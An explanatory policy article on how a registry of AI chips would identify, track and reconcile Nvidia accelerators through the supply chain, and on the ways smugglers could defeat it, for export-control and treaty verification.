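# Tracking AI Chips by Serial Number and Facility: How a Registry Would Work and Why It Is Hard to Enforce

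## What a chip registry is and what it is meant to show

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known kind is the data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU) sold by the American company Nvidia. A chip registry would record each chip's identifier, holder, location and history of transfers. *How We Can Regulate AI*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, describes the idea in its simplest form. Manufacturers already tag advanced chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove, so an agency could store those numbers with the owners' names, update an entry whenever a chip changed hands, and note when a chip broke or went out of service. Comparable records already exist for fissile material, company shares and cars.

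*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes an international registry in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger. Auditors would search the ledger for diversion, meaning the movement of a chip to a place or user that its licence, contract or declaration does not allow. Sastry and his co-authors present this as an option to examine and say they disagree among themselves about which of their options would be desirable.

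### Two purposes

A registry's more immediate purpose is to enforce export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces these controls. An export licence is BIS's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient. The American rules also apply to re-export, which means sending the item on from one foreign country to another. BIS's Entity List contains foreign companies and other parties to whom exporters may not send specified goods without a licence.

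In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described how smugglers usually re-export chips. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, somebody relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but the figure is shaky because it extrapolates from the dozen or so schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. A registry would have listed the shell company as the last holder, and an official who went to look would have found the chips missing while the evidence was still fairly recent, though the registry would not have physically stopped any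 of those shipments.

The more distant purpose is to support agreements between states. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) argues that the checks BIS needs now could later be used to monitor compliance with international agreements on AI, and that export enforcement is a good place to test them. Some of the treaty proposals surveyed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) are modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

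These purposes place different demands on the same record. An export regulator wants leads. Avellar points out that a check can be worth having even if a determined evader can beat it, because it makes evasion more expensive. By that standard, a registry that missed one chip in ten would still be useful to BIS. Governments that had agreed to limit their computing power would need to know each other's totals, so they would worry about the missing tenth. Their registry would also have to list chips that never cross a border, including those in American and Chinese data centres, while a registry for export enforcement could leave out the American ones.

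### From the fab to the data centre

Nvidia designs an accelerator, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes it by printing the design onto silicon wafers in a factory called a fab. TSMC keeps production records for each batch of wafers. For packaging, TSMC or an outsourced assembly and test company cuts the wafer into single chips, joins each chip to its memory in a sealed package and tests the finished package. Whichever company runs the tests keeps the results.

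A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 already regulates this stage. It requires fabs and packaging firms to get a licence before they hand over certain advanced chips, unless BIS counts the designer as approved or authorised, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

A contract manufacturer then mounts the package on a circuit board, which gets a serial number. A server maker builds the boards into servers, commonly with eight accelerators each, and the servers into racks. Its build records show which server each accelerator is in. The server may then pass through a distributor and a reseller, each with invoices and shipping papers for its leg of the journey. Finally, a data-centre operator installs the server and enters it in an equipment inventory.

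A chip leaves records at nearly every step, but they are scattered across half a dozen companies in several countries, and nobody has the job of joining them together. The company with the strongest reason to know where its chips went loses track of them early. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who combine them with other companies' components and sell the finished machines to data centres or cloud providers, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He conceded that smugglers had moved computers containing Nvidia chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying the leak was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

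Huang had an obvious interest in placing the problem far from Nvidia, but his account of the chain matches Tavenner's. An episode from the same hearing illustrates how little a seller can do further along it. Nvidia staff visited a data-centre site in Malaysia in connection with Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. According to Business Today, they could not get permission to open certain boxes, and Nvidia suspended shipments to Megaspeed. Allegations that Megaspeed diverted chips to China remain unproven. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

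Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older way to maintain the chain of custody, in which companies sent employees to watch a production run at the fab, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. This method is expensive, open to abuse and impractical for millions of chips.

### Why chips look trackable

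Advocates of a registry think the task is manageable partly because very few companies make AI hardware. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90%. TSMC fabricates the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can supply. Asterisk counted fewer than two dozen facilities able to produce advanced AI chips. These figures date from 2023 and 2024, and the argument weakens as other manufacturers catch up.

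AI chips are also expensive enough that a few minutes of paperwork per chip is a trivial expense, which would not be true for the processors in phones or washing machines. In 2023, according to Asterisk, the chips most used for AI cost between $10,000 and $40,000 each.

The scale of AI computing also makes it easier to track. Training and serving an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips, along with the networking, power and cooling to run them together. Sastry and colleagues describe data centres as large as several football fields, costing up to several billion dollars, and cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. An inspector can find such a building and count the chips inside. Data and algorithms are much harder to control this way because anyone with a copy can make another, whereas two people cannot use the same computing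 power at the same time.

AI chips are made in a few fabs and most heavily used in a limited number of big buildings, but in between they pass through many small distributors and resellers. Diverted shipments can be small too, and Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers move anything from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 at a time. A registry would therefore start with good entries, because manufacturers could supply them, but the entries would become less reliable with every resale unless somebody checked them. Facilities can also be hard to identify. Sastry and colleagues note that most large data centres hold general-purpose computers, so a satellite picture of one does not show whether there are AI chips inside, and a determined owner could put the chips underground or within another industrial site.

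### Owner, custodian, place and user

A chip can be owned by one company, housed by another and used by a third, and much of the confusion about registries comes from failing to separate these roles. Suppose a leasing company in Singapore buys a batch of servers and places them with a data-centre operator in Malaysia. The operator rents their computing power over the internet to an AI company in Beijing, while the servers stay in Malaysia.

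| Question | Answer in this example | Where a record would be |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chip? | The leasing company in Singapore | Registry, from the sale |
| Who has custody of it? | The operator in Malaysia | Registry, from the delivery |
| Where is it? | The operator's building in Malaysia | Registry, from the declared facility |
| Who uses its computing power? | The AI company in Beijing | The operator's rental contracts and customer files |

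Custody means physical possession of the chip and responsibility for it. A registry should record custody separately because, as Sastry and colleagues observe, whoever possesses a chip can generally stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. An official who wants to inspect the chip or have it switched off has to go to the operator, even if someone else owns the chip.

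If the entries were honest, an official reading the registry would learn the chips' owner, custodian and location. Nothing would look wrong, because the chips are in Malaysia, where the paperwork lists them. The registry would not mention the Beijing company, although it is the only party in the example that American policy is trying to keep away from the chips.

The registry could in principle list renters too, but this would intrude much more on privacy than listing owners. A chip changes owner a few times in its life, while cloud providers rent chips by the hour and the user may change within a day. A field for users would therefore turn a property register into a running log of customers' activity.

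This kind of renting has been common. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips in the mid-2020s but apparently could rent time on them elsewhere, and data centres were built in neighbouring countries to serve them. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* lists Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand among the places where Chinese companies obtained computing power to train AI models.

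In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved against the practice with its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre supplies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. BIS calculates this figure for each chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. TechCrunch put the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*. At eight chips to a server, that is fewer than a hundred servers. BIS also maintains that its 2023 rules already made it illegal to export chips abroad for a Chinese company's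 remote use if that company was the main user. This position may surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia, according to The National Law Review.

The rule makes the gap in a registry matter more. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed in a foreign data centre may need a new authorisation if the use of their computing power changes. In the Malaysian example, the operator could sign a contract with Beijing and need BIS's permission from then on, even though the registry entry would still be correct. BIS relies on customer checks to catch such changes. Exporters must obtain information about who the data centre's customers are and who controls them, and Holland & Knight note that if the data centre cannot or will not supply it, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

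Some critics doubt tracking altogether because of the rental problem. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server, which might be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. The article is right that location doesn't show how a chip is used, but detecting smuggling only requires knowing whether the chip is still in Singapore.

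### What exists in December 2026

Published evidence suggests that no government or international body runs a general registry of AI chips, though a government could keep one without announcing it. Ansari's April 2026 survey mentions chip registries as part of a proposal for a global "pause button" on AI computing. Tavenner's October 2026 account of the information BIS uses lists trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign sites. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) recommends a centralised registry as something regulators might add.

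The United States came close to having a registry by facility. An October 2023 executive order required companies to report the existence and location of large computing clusters and the total computing power in each, but not the individual chips. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

The remaining information is scattered across several sources. Manufacturers' sales and warranty records cover the direct customer well but contain little about later owners. Licence applications record the recipient and the intended use. Under a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, for example, a licence to sell certain chips to China depends on the recipient screening its remote users. The November rule adds to these records by requiring licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies with American headquarters that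 meet certain reporting requirements. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments, but only in those already under investigation, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025).

Remote monitoring is the newest part. Nvidia has introduced a system called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang described to the senators as a means "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The Standard reports that Nvidia said at the end of November 2026 that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology. The proposed Chip Security Act, which would legally require chipmakers to track chips' location, was still before Congress.

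## How an individual chip is identified

Companies along the supply chain already record hardware by number, but they number different objects. A shipping company tracks cartons, a server maker tracks chassis (the metal cases that hold a server's parts), and Nvidia puts serial numbers on circuit boards. Anyone who builds a registry from these records has to choose which number will identify the chip and decide how much to trust the person or program that reports it.

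### From the carton to the silicon

| Identifier | Who can read it | Opened or powered? | What a match proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carton label | Anyone who handles the shipment | Neither | The box has the expected label |
| Chassis serial number | Anyone who can walk up to the server | Neither | The case has the expected label |
| Board or module serial number | Someone with permission to open the server | Opened | The board has the expected label |
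| Number reported by software | An administrator, possibly from far away | Powered | The software returned the expected number |
| Identifier fused into the silicon | An administrator, through software | Powered | The same, unless the chip signs its answer |
| Secret key with a certificate | Nobody should be able to read the key, but anyone with access to the chip can test it | Powered | Something that holds the key answered just now |

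Carton and chassis labels are useful mainly because they are quick to check. A customs officer can scan a carton in seconds, but the barcode only records what somebody claimed to put inside. Chassis numbers are more convenient in a working data centre, where an inspector can account for eight accelerators with one scan, but the scan would give the same result if somebody had removed all eight.

The serial number on the board is closer to the chip. According to a guide by Nvidia (2023), every Nvidia GPU has a sticker with its serial number and a barcode, normally on the rear plate of the card. An inspector generally can't see the sticker unless the operator takes the server out of service and opens it. Operators rent these machines out by the hour, so they will not want to do this often.

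Administrators can also use software to get the serial number printed on the sticker, without opening the machine. The GPU monitoring program nvidia-smi displays it as long as the machine is running with Nvidia's driver installed. Many servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection that lets administrators look up serial numbers remotely. Nvidia cautions that some servers lack a controller and that some controllers cannot list GPU serial numbers.

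Confidential computing, a mode that hides customers' data from the data centre's operator, may rule out a convenient way to take inventory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that GPUs in this mode give the controller only anonymous information about the card's health.

Several GPUs on one board may share a serial number, as Nvidia warns in the manual for nvidia-smi, so a registry that relied on serial numbers could count two chips as one. Nvidia also gives each GPU a UUID (a universally unique identifier), which never changes, and a 64-bit "Per Device Identifier". These would make better registry entries because they belong to the individual GPU. However, the UUID does not appear on any physical label, so an inspector cannot check it by looking at the hardware, and a registry would need to hold the serial number as well. The index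 that an operator sees on screen, such as "GPU 3", would not be a suitable identifier because it can change when the machine restarts.

Manufacturers can also burn an identifier permanently into the silicon by altering microscopic fuses, usually while they test the chip. Nobody can practically move the number to another chip. But software has to report it, and anyone who has seen the number can write a program that reports it from a different machine. Proving a chip's identity therefore requires something that other machines cannot reproduce.

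### How a chip proves its identity

Device attestation is a cryptographic exchange in which a chip proves that it holds a secret key installed at manufacture. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia fuses a key onto the GPU, and this key is the basis of the GPU's identity.

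Nvidia vouches for the chip's public key with a certificate. It signs that certificate using the key of a higher one, and repeats this up to a root certificate that verifiers already trust. Nvidia's certificate site lists a device root and two layers of intermediate certificates below it.

The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The verifier, who could be a regulator or the operator of the machine, generates a fresh random number and sends it to the chip.
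2. The chip puts the number into a report, together with measurements of its firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip itself), and signs the report.
3. The verifier checks that the number in the report is the one it sent. Someone who had recorded an old reply before selling the chip would fail at this point.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the public key in the chip's certificate, and follows the chain of certificates up to Nvidia's root.
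5. The verifier asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any certificate in the chain, for example because somebody stole the key.
6. The verifier compares the firmware measurements with reference values from Nvidia, which would expose altered firmware.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists a separate result for each of these checks. The revocation service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". In the sample exchange in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, a "good" response is valid for one day, so a verifier who relies on a saved response could miss a revocation for about that long.

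The results also include the GPU's model and a "Universal Entity Id", but not the board's serial number. A registry would therefore need a trustworthy record of which serial number goes with which cryptographic identity. The operator could read both from a running machine and submit them, but the link would be only as reliable as the operator. Nvidia or the server maker could record the pair more reliably at the factory, before anyone has a reason to misreport it.

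Successful attestation shows that something with access to the right key has just responded, which is much better evidence than a sticker. It does not show who owns the chip or where it is, although a verifier can time the reply to calculate the chip's maximum possible distance, as a later section explains.

### What current GPUs support

Nvidia made attestation a regular feature when it introduced confidential computing in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. An answer in the Nvidia developer forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* described support in late 2024 as "effectively just Hopper". The previous generation, Ampere, had only a proof of concept. Hopper's successor, Blackwell, also supports attestation, and Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same procedure for single GPUs in both generations.

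Fleet Intelligence, the Nvidia monitoring service that Huang described to senators, can track the inventory and health of Hopper GPUs, but Nvidia limits its attestation to Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. An H100 can therefore appear in the service without proof of its identity, even though Nvidia's confidential-computing tools can verify it. This leaves a considerable gap for export enforcement, since H100s and H200s are among the chips that the American rules restrict. For the newer generations, the service checks each GPU daily or on demand. The service is opt-in, and customers install it themselves, so a machine without the software would not appear.

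Older chips are even harder to bring into a registry. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring AI training, Shavit (2023) noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Governments might not be able to retrofit these chips or even find them. A registry could still list an older chip such as an Ampere GPU, but it would have to rely on the serial number and on someone being willing to open the server.

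Verification also depends heavily on Nvidia. The company makes the GPU, issues its certificate and runs the revocation service, and it often runs the verifier too. Even Intel's Trust Authority forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service and returns an error if that service is down. On equipment with a separate security chip, Nvidia supports only certificates under its own root, so a registry authority could not install its own. BIS could probably accept this arrangement, but a rival government might not, as the section on international inspections discusses.

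The underlying commands are less tied to one company, because Nvidia uses an industry standard called SPDM to fetch certificates, challenge a device and read its measurements. A registry could in principle use the same kind of exchange with other manufacturers' accelerators, if each manufacturer had its own keys, certificates and revocation service.

### Parent and child records

A registry would need more than a perfect identifier for every chip, because people move and sell chips inside larger machines. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, is a rack of 72 GPUs in 18 trays, with two boards per tray and two GPUs per board. The rack, trays and boards can each have their own serial numbers.

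A registry can handle this with parent and child records. The rack is the parent of its trays, a tray is the parent of its boards, and a board is the parent of its GPUs. If the owner moves the whole rack to another building, the registry updates one address rather than 72. Nvidia-smi already provides much of the information. For each GPU, it can display the serial number of the chassis, the slot within the chassis and the position of the tray, according to Nvidia's manual.

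Suppose that a board in tray 7 fails in August and a technician replaces it. The rack keeps its serial number and still has 72 GPUs, but two of them are different GPUs. The records should then look like this:

| Object | Parent | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tray 7 | Rack 1 | 3 March | Still there |
| Board A, with GPUs A1 and A2 | Tray 7 | 3 March | 12 August |
| Board B, with GPUs B1 and B2 | Tray 7 | 12 August | Still there |
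| Board A, with GPUs A1 and A2 | Repair centre | 12 August | Still there |

A registry that recorded only "Rack 1, 72 GPUs" would not show that Board A had been replaced. The entry would be equally correct whether the board went to the repair centre, a scrapyard or a buyer in Shenzhen. If a site had 100 such racks and replaced 2% of its boards in a year (figures assumed for illustration), 144 GPUs would leave through the repair process, enough to fill two racks.

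Technicians already do some of the necessary bookkeeping. Dell's PowerEdge support page shows how to find a failed GPU by matching its serial number to a slot in the server's inventory report. Dell says the UUID also works, but the serial number is easier to search for. A registry would need the same match, plus a dated entry for the removed part. An operator could also run the inventory every month, compare it with the previous one, and investigate any board that had changed without explanation.

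The registry has to link each board's record to the individual GPUs on it, because a repair centre may take a board apart. If it moved a working GPU to another board, the original board's record would be wrong even if its sticker were intact. Few data centres would attempt such a repair themselves, but a company that refurbishes accelerators might.

### Detached labels, copied numbers and stolen keys

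A genuine identifier can be separated from the hardware it is supposed to identify. Somebody can peel off a label, or leave a server's chassis in place and sell the accelerators inside. To detect this, an inspector can open some servers, compare the board numbers with the server maker's build records, and then run attestation on the GPUs.

Attestation has a similar problem, because a server's valid answer to an inspector's challenge may have come over the network from a GPU somewhere else. The inspector can rule this out by disconnecting the server from the network during the test, or make it harder to hide by timing the reply.

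Smugglers can also copy an identifier so that it appears on two objects, and press reports from December 2024 suggest that some have done this. According to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *US' commerce dept asks Nvidia to probe how chips ended up*, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia to find out how its products had reached China, and Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. Some customers allegedly copied the serial numbers of Super Micro servers containing Nvidia chips and attached the copies to other servers. In some cases, smugglers also allegedly changed the serial numbers in the servers' operating systems.

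The evidence for this is thinner than the number of articles suggests, because all three rely on one report by the technology publication The Information. That report cited unnamed people, including one close to Super Micro for the copied numbers. Reuters relayed it, and Quartz's *Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell how its advanced AI chips ended up* drew on it. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) also drew on it when it mentioned the customer audits three months later.

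Reuters reported that five people involved in smuggling told The Information they had so far evaded detection during Super Micro's inspections, though they may have been boasting. People sometimes retell the story as if the spot checks had found the copies, which Reuters' account does not support. Super Micro told Reuters that it investigates unauthorised exports and acts against them. Dell said that it takes action against partners that break the rules, up to ending the relationship.

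If the account is accurate, the smugglers copied the identifier that is easiest to copy. The reports describe numbers on servers, and an inspector who reads only the outside of a server cannot distinguish an original label from a good copy. Prosecutors' allegations about dummy servers in a later Super Micro case (see the section on facility inspections) point to the same weakness. Reading the number through software as well would help little if the operator had changed it there too. A GPU with a secret key would be much harder to imitate because the inspector sends it a different challenge each time.

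A registry can catch some copied serial numbers without cryptography. If two facilities declare the same serial number, at least one declaration is wrong, and a simple search will find the duplicate. A search can also find a warranty claim from Shanghai on a server that is supposedly running in Kuala Lumpur. But this works only if both devices appear in some record, and a smuggler has a strong incentive to keep the diverted one out of all of them.

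Stealing a GPU's secret key is harder than copying a sticker, but it would defeat the strongest check. Someone who extracted the key could put it on an ordinary computer, ship the GPU to China and use the computer to answer the challenges. Nertney and Mandakolathur say confidential computing should withstand basic physical attacks, such as a device that eavesdrops on the connection between the GPU and the rest of the server, but they place "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. This limit is sensible for a customer worried about a data centre technician snooping, but a smuggler owns the GPU, can work on it for months and may be willing to ruin a few.

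The damage also depends on which key the thief gets. A key taken from one GPU can hide the absence of only that GPU, so a smuggler with a thousand GPUs would have to extract a thousand keys. A thief who got one of the keys Nvidia uses to sign certificates could create valid identities for GPUs that never existed. Nvidia can revoke certificates, and its certificate site has a page for reporting compromised ones, but somebody has to notice the theft first. Revoking an intermediate certificate would also invalidate the certificates of legitimate GPUs that depend on it. A verifier could look for the same identity being used in two places at once, but that search has the same weakness as the search for duplicate serial numbers.

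### Unclonable functions, enclosures and missile tags

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that measures tiny manufacturing differences between chips, so that a chip can generate its key from them instead of storing it. In one common design, the chip calculates the key from the pattern of ones and zeros that its memory cells settle into when the power comes on. This makes the key harder to steal, because a thief who takes the chip apart while it is off will not find the key in storage. The pattern varies a little with temperature and age, so the chip needs error correction to produce the same key every time.

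However, a PUF can be cloned despite its name. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013), Helfmeier and colleagues used a focused ion beam to alter a second chip until its memory produced the same pattern as the first. Few smugglers have a laboratory that could do this, but a government might. A thief could also try to capture the key while the chip was using it. A PUF would therefore make key theft harder, but only in new chips, since nobody can add one to an H100 that is already installed.

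Another approach is to put the sensitive parts in an enclosure that shows evidence if opened. Ansari compares two published designs for hardware that would restrict or record a chip's use. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, which provides redundancy, but no single boundary protects them all. The other places a "guarantee processor" in an enclosure between the AI chip and the outside world. This design is easier to protect physically, but its security depends on one component, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

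Ansari argues that designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with, and compares this to the assurance that international nuclear inspectors seek. This seems the more realistic goal for a registry too, but it requires continuing inspections, because a broken seal is evidence only if somebody looks at it. Technicians also open servers for ordinary repairs, so a seal around the whole server would often break for innocent reasons. The enclosure would instead have to surround the board or the GPU module and let the heat out.

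Arms-control researchers faced a version of this problem during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to verify limits on the number of missiles. *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, written by Steve Fetter and Thomas Garwin in the late 1980s, describes a solution. Each side would get one tag for each missile that the treaty allowed. Inspectors would not need to count every missile at once, because a single missile without a valid tag would be a violation. The tags had to be impossible to copy or to move from one missile to another.

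The reflective-particle tag, a kind of visible PUF that Sandia National Laboratories developed for this purpose, meets both conditions fairly well. A technician applies clear plastic containing tiny reflective crystals to the surface of the missile. A reading device lights the patch from several angles and photographs the glints. An inspector later repeats the photographs and compares the two sets. A forger would have to place a great many crystals at exactly the right angles, and peeling the tag off would disturb the pattern.

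The same plastic could go on a GPU module, and it would tie a physical object to a registry entry more firmly than a sticker can. But there are millions of AI chips to tag, compared with thousands of missiles for the superpowers, and most of the chips are in hot, crowded machines where a cooling plate may cover the obvious place for a tag. An inspector would also have to open the server to read it. The tag would identify only the surface it is attached to, which may be a board or a metal lid rather than the chip itself, so a careful inspector would want the GPU to attest as well.

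Fetter and Garwin's argument also depends on every legal missile having a tag, since otherwise an untagged missile would not be incriminating. AI chips do not yet meet this condition. Until nearly all legal accelerators are tagged, an untagged H100 found by an inspector might be a legal chip made before tagging began.

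## How the registry is built and kept in balance

Once chips have usable identifiers, a registry needs a record for each chip and rules about who must update it. The record should let an official find the chip and let someone at the rack check that the entry is correct. Seven fields would provide most of the information needed.

| Field | Example | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Board serial number and the chip's cryptographic identity | Manufacturer |
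| Model | H200 | Manufacturer |
| Holder | Owner in Singapore, custodian in Malaysia | Both parties to the transfer |
| Facility | A declared facility in Johor | Operator |
| Rack position | Hall 2, rack 31, server 4, slot 6 | Operator |
| Status | In service | Operator |
| Last check | 12 May, by signed reply from the chip | Whoever made the check |

A declared facility is a site that its operator or government has reported as holding registered chips. The last field should give the method of the check as well as its date, since some checks are much weaker than others.

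*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) contains the most concrete published version, a draft regulation that BIS could add to its export rules. Anyone transferring chips would email BIS a spreadsheet listing each item's serial number, product name and export classification, and whether it has been declared lost. The spreadsheet would also include contact details for the new owner and for the owner or operator of the new site, and the transfer's expected start and end dates. The draft defines "serial number" as the most tamper-resistant identifier that an inspector can read on the device, so BIS could move from stickers to something better without rewriting the rule.

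The draft form covers transfers, so it has no field for rack position or last check. An inspector who relied on it would find the right building but not know which of several hundred racks to open. Under the draft, a sale or a change of address must be reported, but loans and leases do not count as changes of ownership. If a leasing company brought in a new operator and left the servers where they were, a different company would control the chips and nobody would have to report it.

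### The events that change a record

| Event | Who reports it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer | Opens the record |
| Sale or resale | Seller and buyer | Owner |
| Shipment | Sender | Status becomes "in transit", with an expected arrival date |
| Receipt | Receiver | Custodian and facility |
| Installation | Operator | Rack position, and status becomes "in service" |
| Move | Operator, or both operators if the chip changes site | Rack position or facility |
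| Repair | Operator and repair centre | Custodian and status |
| Loss | Last holder | Status becomes "lost" |
| Destruction | Holder and scrap company | Closes the record |

The registry should store each event as a new dated entry and work out the current state from the whole list. If a clerk types the wrong rack number, the correction is another entry, and the mistake stays visible. If corrections overwrote earlier entries, an investigator could not tell an honest correction from an attempt to falsify the record.

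Reports that a chip was lost or destroyed deserve the most suspicion. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an earlier proposal by the same two researchers, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), which would require owners to report chips they resell, destroy or lose. A smuggler could falsely report a chip destroyed so that people stop looking for it. To check such a report, the registry's operator could ask for a second one from the scrap company, or for the destroyed board itself.

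### Why both sides should report a transfer

Under Grunewald and Fist's draft, only the previous owner has to report a transfer. BIS would learn that 256 servers had left Singapore for Johor, but not whether they arrived. If the receiver also had to report, a computer could compare the two reports and flag any serial number that appeared in only one.

The buyer and seller would also have some reason to check each other's reports. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the latest holder in the chain of custody responsible when a chip is diverted. A seller would therefore want the transfer recorded quickly, because it is responsible for the chips until then, and a buyer would not want to sign for chips that never arrived.

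An unmatched report can point to different problems, depending on whether the sender's or the receiver's half is missing. If the sender reports a shipment but the receiver doesn't, the chips may be late, stolen or diverted on the way, or the receiver may not exist. If a receiver reports chips that no sender has reported, either someone earlier in the supply chain sold them off the books or someone mistyped a serial number. If the sender lists 256 servers and the receiver lists 254, investigators can start with the two unmatched servers and the companies that handled that leg of the shipment.

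Most unmatched reports will probably be late paperwork. The draft gives the owner until the end of the month after the transfer, so a company that shipped chips on 1 March could wait until 30 April to report them, and a smuggler could easily have them in China by then. The expected completion date on the form would help, since registry staff could start asking questions when that date passed without a receipt.

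Matching reports does not catch a receiver who plans to divert the chips later. A shell company in Malaysia can truthfully confirm delivery, then ship the servers on to China and report nothing. Every report still has a match, and the registry continues to show the chips in Malaysia. Someone has to compare the site's records with what is actually there to discover that the chips are gone.

### Balancing a facility's books

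Ansari compares a registry that follows chips from fabrication to destruction with the accounting that nuclear inspectors have long used. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a separate account for each area of a country's nuclear plants. The operator reports what nuclear material came in and went out, and periodically takes stock of what is there. Ansari thinks the chip registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

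For chips, the sums are simple:

- Book inventory = opening stock + receipts − removals
- Missing chips = book inventory − physical inventory

The book inventory is what the records imply the facility should hold, and the physical inventory is what a count finds. Take an imaginary data centre over one year:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10,000 |
| Received | +2,048 |
| Sent for repair | −120 |
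| Transferred to another site | −500 |
| Scrapped | −28 |
| **Book inventory** | **11,400** |
| **Physical inventory** | **11,384** |
| **Missing** | **16** |

Sixteen chips would fill exactly two eight-GPU servers. This suggests that whole servers are missing, since GPUs that failed one at a time would be less likely to add up to a multiple of eight. The servers may be in another hall, on a truck whose paperwork is late, or diverted to Shenzhen. Because the registry lists individual chips, the operator can compare the chips expected with the chips found and identify the sixteen missing serial numbers.

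Comparing the lists also catches substitutions that comparing the totals would miss. An operator who sold sixteen H200s could replace them with sixteen older GPUs, and the total would still be 11,400. But the lists would show sixteen identifiers missing and sixteen that nobody had declared at this site.

A dishonest operator would find it easier to change the books. If the operator reported 44 scrapped chips instead of 28, the book inventory would fall to 11,384 and match the count. Two-sided reporting makes this harder. The repair centre should have the 120 chips sent to it, the other site should have received 500, and the scrap company should have a record of 28. Each chip removed from one facility's account should either appear in another account or be destroyed in a way that someone else can confirm.

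A gap of sixteen chips is about 0.14% of the stock and too few to train a leading AI model. But Grunewald and Fist warn that smugglers can combine many small orders into a much larger cluster once the servers are in China. If a hundred facilities each lost two servers, the total would be 1,600 chips.

### Why chips should balance exactly

Nuclear plants that handle material in bulk can't account for it exactly. In a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, the plutonium is dissolved in liquid for part of the process and is a powder for another part. Workers estimate the amount by weighing containers and analysing samples, and some of it sticks to the inside of pipes. If such a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, its records could be off by 80 kg without any theft. The IAEA treats about 8 kg of plutonium as possibly enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore have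 to judge whether a gap is larger than measurement error would explain.

Inspectors can count chips as whole units, as they do sealed nuclear fuel assemblies, so the records should balance exactly. Any discrepancy means that somebody has made a mistake or a chip is missing. The fab is an exception because some chips on each wafer fail testing, and the number varies from wafer to wafer. An account that starts there would have to include the rejects. One that starts with the finished package avoids this problem but would miss anything that left the fab before packaging.

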